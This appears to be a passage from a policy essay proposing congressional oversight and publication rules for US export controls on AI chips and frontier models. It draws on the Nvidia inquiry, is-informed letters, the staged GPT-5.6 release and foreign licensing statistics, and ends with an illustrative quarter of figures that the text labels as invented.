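Gregory Meeks, who will chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told ABC's *This Week* that his investigation of Nvidia will continue next year (ABC News, *‘This is only the beginning’*, 2026). He wants to know about the $25 million the company donated towards a White House ballroom, a month or two before the administration allowed H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House investigators that the donation and the export controls were "completely independent and unrelated".

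Meeks's other questions are more useful for designing an oversight system. In House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), he asks why the administration didn't vet H200 applications carefully and why it adopted no new rules against smuggling. He also raises a problem with records, since a committee can't review decisions made by text message if nobody saved the texts. He says Huang regularly deletes his, probably including some with the president, but has now promised to keep them.

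Senator Warren is expected to take over the Senate Banking Committee. She hasn't formally announced her agenda, but an aide told CNBC that she wants tighter controls on AI chip exports to China and expects administration officials and technology executives to preserve documents, according to EconoTimes' *Warren’s Proposed Banking Agenda Targets Costs and Tech Oversight* (2026). Senator Van Hollen's plan also includes stronger export controls and would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies.

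Some of this will continue whichever party is in charge. Mast wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act and published the licence records. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the Senate version, called the hearing with Huang the most bipartisan he had ever taken part in, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). But investigations of a scandal end when people lose interest. The new majority should use its first months to pass a standing rule, which would still apply when the next questionable licence attracts no attention.

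### A model oversight clause

The clause below would work with either an interagency committee or a deciding office, and it uses "the coordinator" in the same sense as the definitions clause. The waiting period would add 30 days to a contested case, lengthening it from 45 to 75 days under the office and from 90 to 120 under the committee. This delay is acceptable only because the waiting period applies to a few large exports to adversaries.

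| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Every three months, the coordinator sends one report on AI access to all the committees that oversee BIS, OFAC, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, NIST and CISA, and to both appropriations committees. It covers licences, refusals, listings, sanctions and emergency orders, with a classified annex. | No committee now sees a whole case. If they all get the same text, departments can't give each committee a different account. |
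| 2. The coordinator tells the committees within two days when officials restrict a frontier model. This includes letters to one company and informal requests that last more than seven days. | Restrictions may be urgent, so notice comes afterwards. Otherwise officials could avoid Congress by asking a developer for a favour. |
| 3. BIS gives 30 days' notice before it licenses chips above the data-centre rule's threshold of 12 million units of processing performance, or the unpublished weights of a covered frontier model, for a buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country under a US arms embargo. It adds up a buyer's licences over 12 months. | Nobody can recall chips or weights. The annual total stops exporters from splitting a big order into small ones. |
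| 4. Each chamber votes on a joint resolution of disapproval within the 30 days if a fifth of its members ask for one. The licence goes ahead unless the resolution becomes law. | *Chadha* requires a law. The guaranteed vote stops party leaders from protecting a president by keeping the resolution off the floor. |
| 5. The president may waive the wait for one named export, with written reasons. An official who took part in the decision testifies within 14 days. | Real emergencies happen. A waiver for a single export is harder to abuse than the one that covered $8 billion of arms. |
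| 6. Any statutory power to restrict remote use of models expires after five years unless Congress renews it. Controls on chips and weights don't expire. | Congress should revisit a new power once it has seen how agencies use it. A lapse in the older controls could push the president back to emergency powers. |
| 7. The chair or senior minority member of any listed committee can get a case file within ten working days. Officials keep records of contacts with companies, including text messages. ECRA's limits on disclosure apply. | This extends the right that exists for BIS to OFAC and CAISI, and lets the minority ask questions that the majority would prefer to avoid. Intelligence sources stay with the intelligence committees. |
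| 8. The departments' inspectors general jointly review a sample of cases each year. GAO audits the whole system every two years and can see the classified files. | A single inspector general can't follow a case across departments, and GAO alone would be too slow. |
| 9. If a report is more than 30 days late, the heads of the responsible departments lose a tenth of their travel budgets until it arrives. The money for licensing staff is exempt. | A deadline without a penalty is easy to ignore, but exporters shouldn't wait longer because a secretary missed one. |

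## What to publish and what to keep confidential

Reports to Congress reach a small number of people with a right to read them. Developers, their customers and allied governments know only what officials publish, or what leaks. The information that an access regime produces falls into four groups:

| Information | Who gains if it is public | What could go wrong | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
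| Rules and criteria | Developers, buyers and allies, who can plan; judges, who can compare a decision with the rule | Evaders arrange products or deals to fall just below a threshold | Publish, except test questions and methods of catching violators |
| Individual decisions | Competitors, customers, and foreign companies that don't know officials suspect them | Rivals learn trade secrets; a suspect gets a warning | Publish a summary of every restriction; keep licence files closed |
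| Aggregate statistics | Exporters, Congress and journalists | With so few frontier developers, a small total can identify one of them | Publish every quarter |
| Contacts with companies | Rivals with worse connections | Companies talk less frankly to officials | Publish who spoke to whom about which case, but not what they said |

Licence approvals should be kept more confidential than restrictions. An application names the buyer, the product and the price. The law firm Troutman's *Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) warns that suppliers may object when they learn where their parts are going, even if the sale is legal. A company can sue over a leak, but by then its reputation has suffered, as a lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025). A restriction can take a product away from people who have paid for it, and they have a good claim to know why.

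### What the United States keeps secret

ECRA's confidentiality provision, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, requires officials to withhold licence applications, the decisions on them, requests for advisory opinions, and evidence from investigations, even when someone requests them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Commerce Secretary can release any of them by finding that publication is in the national interest. Applicants can learn more than the public, because the licensing rules printed after the U.S. Code's *§ 4814. Administration of export controls* give them access to the status of their case and the reason for a refusal.

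The provision doesn't mention is-informed letters. It covers information "submitted or obtained" in connection with export controls, a phrase that fits poorly with a letter BIS wrote itself. BIS could probably publish its letters now, though its lawyers might argue that the letters count as licence determinations. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Freedom of Information Act Program* lists advisory opinions and the charges in enforcement cases among the records BIS posts, but not these letters.

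ECRA also lets BIS make rules without first asking for public comments. BIS still gave the public 60 days to comment on the November data-centre rule, although the rule took effect first. Nobody outside the company that receives a letter can comment on it. Industry also lost some informal access in 2025, when BIS began restricting the public sessions of its technical advisory committees, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025).

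The other two kinds of secrecy are the classified cyber benchmark and informal requests to developers, which may leave no public document at all.

### A rule that only one company knows

Suppose BIS tells one chip designer by letter that it needs a licence to sell a certain chip to a Chinese university. A competitor with an equally good chip gets no letter and makes the sale, so the first company loses money and the university gets its chips anyway. Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) that some recipients think the letters are unfair because BIS doesn't always send them to competitors.

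Companies without a letter may also avoid legal sales. When BIS sent a batch of letters in May 2025, trade lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that clients who had not received one were asking what the letters meant for their existing purchase contracts.

Private letters can also contain mistakes that go uncorrected, because a company that doesn't know it has been named can't send BIS the documents that would clear it. According to Export Compliance Daily, several foreign companies said in 2024 that they hadn't known BIS had named them in "red flag" letters, which warn exporters about suspicious buyers. Some said BIS was wrong about them.

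Allied governments have to guess on a larger scale. After the June letter to Anthropic, a British official deciding whether a hospital could depend on an American model had no published criteria and could not tell whether the next letter would go to OpenAI or Google.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The next restriction didn't involve a letter. On 25 June 2026, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model the day before with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant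 part of the government had tested and approved it.

The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies. OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that these partners' participation "has been shared with the government". But Altman had reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). A security company that was left out needs to know who made the decision, so that it can tell whether to complain to OpenAI or to the White House. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* noted that the criteria for choosing customers were also unclear.

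Outsiders couldn't even establish who lifted the restriction. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cleared the wider release. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House cleared it. Both the department and the White House could have done so.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI also objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default because it kept the model from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

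If officials don't explain a restriction, people will suspect their motives. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, told The Information that export controls can rein in AI labs (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Without a published reason, a customer who loses access to a model can't tell whether officials are worried about foreign hackers or are disciplining the developer.

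### Do published criteria help evaders?

Woodward and Rogoyski want the governments that control frontier AI to "publish criteria and process". They argue that unexplained letters maximise uncertainty and push users towards rival suppliers. They also advise dependent countries to negotiate for advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies.

They are right about the uncertainty. Their claim about rival suppliers is plausible but rests largely on the June episode, and they acknowledge generalising from a single case. Published criteria wouldn't have kept Fable 5 online if officials believed the jailbreak met them. Allied users might have gained more from a day's notice and a list of exempt hospitals and power companies.

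The usual objection to publishing thresholds is that they help evaders, and the chip controls are a good example. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, a version of its A100 slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and BIS took about a year to close the gap. BIS says the November data-centre rule responded to another way around published controls.

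But secrecy wouldn't have prevented the A800. Nvidia had to know the limit to obey it, and BIS had given the company roughly the same limit in a private letter that August. Any control that companies apply for themselves has this problem. A secret threshold can work only when officials check every case, and even then a developer can learn a lot about the threshold from which of its models they stop.

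Banking law offers a better way to deal with evasion. The rule that American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 is public. Splitting a payment to stay under that figure is itself a crime, and a bank that reports a customer as suspicious may not tell the customer. BIS could similarly publish the amount of computing power or the level of hacking ability that triggers a control, forbid deals designed to stay just below it, and keep confidential which data centres its agents are watching.

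BIS can publish new controls quickly through 0Y521, a holding category for new technologies that it hasn't yet fitted into the control list. In January 2020 it used the category for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. Mayer Brown suggests using the category again once officials know which features of a model worry them, so that all developers would know the threshold.

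### Four reports worth copying

| Publication | What it contains | Names companies? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK licensing statistics | Licences issued, refused and revoked; goods and destinations; days taken | No | About five months after the quarter |
| EU annual dual-use report | Number and value of authorisations; refusals, breaches and penalties | No | About 18 months after the year |
| OFAC enforcement notices | What the company did, how OFAC set the penalty, lessons for others | Yes | Often years after the conduct |
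| Foreign-investment committee's annual report | Filings, investigations and withdrawals; buyers' countries and industries; days taken | No | Seven or eight months after the year |

Britain's quarterly figures are the best model. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) records 2,705 decisions on standard licences in the first quarter of 2026, made up of 2,594 approvals, 110 refusals and one revocation. It also reports missed targets. On the newer of the government's two computer systems, which handled most cases, officials finished 66% within 20 working days, against a target of 70%, and 92% within 60, against a target of 99%. The explanations for these delays are less impressive, because the commentary gives the same three for the quarter as for the whole of 2025: complex cases, geopolitics and the new computer system.

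The value of standard British licences fell from £143.0 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025. The fall seems mostly due to exporters choosing the values themselves, with some asking for far more than they expect to ship. American reports on chips should therefore count the chips' processing performance as well as their dollar value. The British figures include withdrawn applications in processing times but not in decisions, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls*. An agency that counts this way could hide refusals by persuading applicants to withdraw, unless it reports withdrawals separately.

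Five months is too long to wait for news about AI, and the British government can publish licence data faster than its regular schedule. Citing parliamentary and public interest, it released *Israel export control licensing data* (2026), which covered licences up to 28 February 2026, at a time when its regular statistics stopped at September 2025.

The EU is slower to publish but counts one sensitive technology separately. In 2024 its members received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance equipment, approved 293 and refused 13, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Frontier models could be counted separately too. But the Commission can't give a precise breakdown by product or destination for "global" licences, which cover many shipments and made up 47% of the authorised value. If American officials approve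 a developer's whole list of foreign customers at once, they should also report how many of those customers get access.

OFAC's notices are the most useful to other companies because they explain mistakes. In April 2023 OFAC described how Microsoft had supplied software and services to blocked parties and embargoed places more than 1,300 times, often through resellers that hadn't told Microsoft who the final customer was. Its screening had also missed some names in Cyrillic and Chinese. Another cloud company with the same faults could use the notice to find and fix them.

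The foreign-investment committee does not name the buyers who withdraw and refile, but it reports how often this happens, so readers can see when its legal deadlines are misleading.

### A publication template

The coordinator should publish four things.

1. **Order summaries.** Within five working days of any restriction on a named company, a page giving the product, legal basis, reasons, responsible official, people affected, terms for exemptions, end date and any department's dissent. This covers is-informed letters and informal requests that last more than seven days.
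2. **Quarterly counts.** Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the number of cases by outcome, including withdrawals, the days taken, and the age of cases still open.
3. **Disagreements.** In the same report, how often each department objected, which level settled the dispute, and who prevailed.
4. **Contact log.** Within five working days, the date, participants and case number of each conversation between a company and an official about a pending case, and who asked for it.

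The first item would have answered most of the questions about GPT-5.6:

| Order summary | What outsiders could learn about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Who made the request | Two White House offices, according to an unnamed source |
| Legal basis | None given; OpenAI called it voluntary |
| Reason | Security concerns about a model with "Mythos-like" capability |
| Who kept access | About 20 companies, chosen by unpublished criteria |
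| Condition for ending it | Further testing, with no published standard |
| Who ended it | Commerce or the White House, depending on the report |

Officials should not publish anything that would help an attacker, such as how a jailbreak works. They could also withhold a foreign buyer's name for 60 days to protect an investigation. Keeping the restriction itself secret would achieve less, because the buyer will soon work out why its chips have stopped arriving.

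The figures on disagreements should be easy to compile. In *McCaul Again Requests BIS Provide Information Asked for in November*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman asks BIS which agencies it had consulted on each licence, and which cases had gone to the Operating Committee and why. He also asks for all its is-informed letters. In the rest of the title, the committee complains that BIS had given information to the media instead.

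Contact logs have precedents too. Anyone who lobbies the Federal Communications Commission in person about most pending rules must file a public note of the conversation, normally within two working days. The White House office that reviews regulations lists its meetings with outsiders. For AI, officials should delay entries about an unreleased model until its launch, since rivals could infer from even a case number that a model is coming. A log would have made it easier to check the disputed reports about Nvidia's contacts in the Megaspeed case.

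The president could start this without a new statute. The Commerce Secretary would find that publication is in the national interest, and the other departments would contribute on the president's orders. A later secretary could reverse that finding, so Congress should eventually put the template into law.

### Reading an invented quarter

All the figures and companies below are invented. They assume a committee with the repaired procedure.

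| AI licence applications | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Open at the start | 17 | 18 |
| Received | 61 | 64 |
| Approved | 38 | 41 |
| Approved with conditions | 10 | 9 |
| Refused | 5 | 4 |
| Withdrawn | 7 | 6 |
| Open at the end | 18 | 22 |
| Median days to close a case | 34 | 29 |
| Open for more than 90 days at the end | 2 | 9 |
| Of those, waiting for the applicant | 1 | 2 |
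| Longest wait to publish an Entity List decision | 4 working days | 23 working days |

Nine of the 18 applications open at the start of April were still open at the end of June, and only two of those nine were waiting for the applicant. Officials seem to have closed the easy cases and left the hard ones. A press release could leave this out and mention only that the typical case now takes 29 days, down from 34. The last row shows that Commerce took 23 working days to publish a decision the committee had already made, when the limit was five.

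Now take two developers, Alder and Birch, which both applied to give similar models to customers in the same group of countries:

| April to June | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | 8 | 8 |
| Took more than 45 days | 1 | 6 |
| Defense objected | 2 | 2 |
| Approved over Defense's objection | 2 | 0 |
| Contacts with political appointees | 11 | 1 |

Seven of the 16 cases were slow. If slowness had nothing to do with the company, the chance that Alder would have at most one of the seven is 232 in 11,440, or about 2%. The chance of a split this uneven in favour of either company is about 4%. That is suspicious but far from proof, especially since a reader comparing four developers checks six pairs every quarter and will sometimes find a gap like this by chance.

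Readers can use the contact log to decide which approvals to examine more closely. Suppose it shows that Alder's chief executive called the Commerce Secretary three days before each of the two approvals that Defense had opposed. Alder might have offered extra monitoring during those calls, in which case the approvals should carry conditions. If they carry none, a journalist would have good reason to ask Commerce why it granted them, and an inspector general would have reason to review both files.
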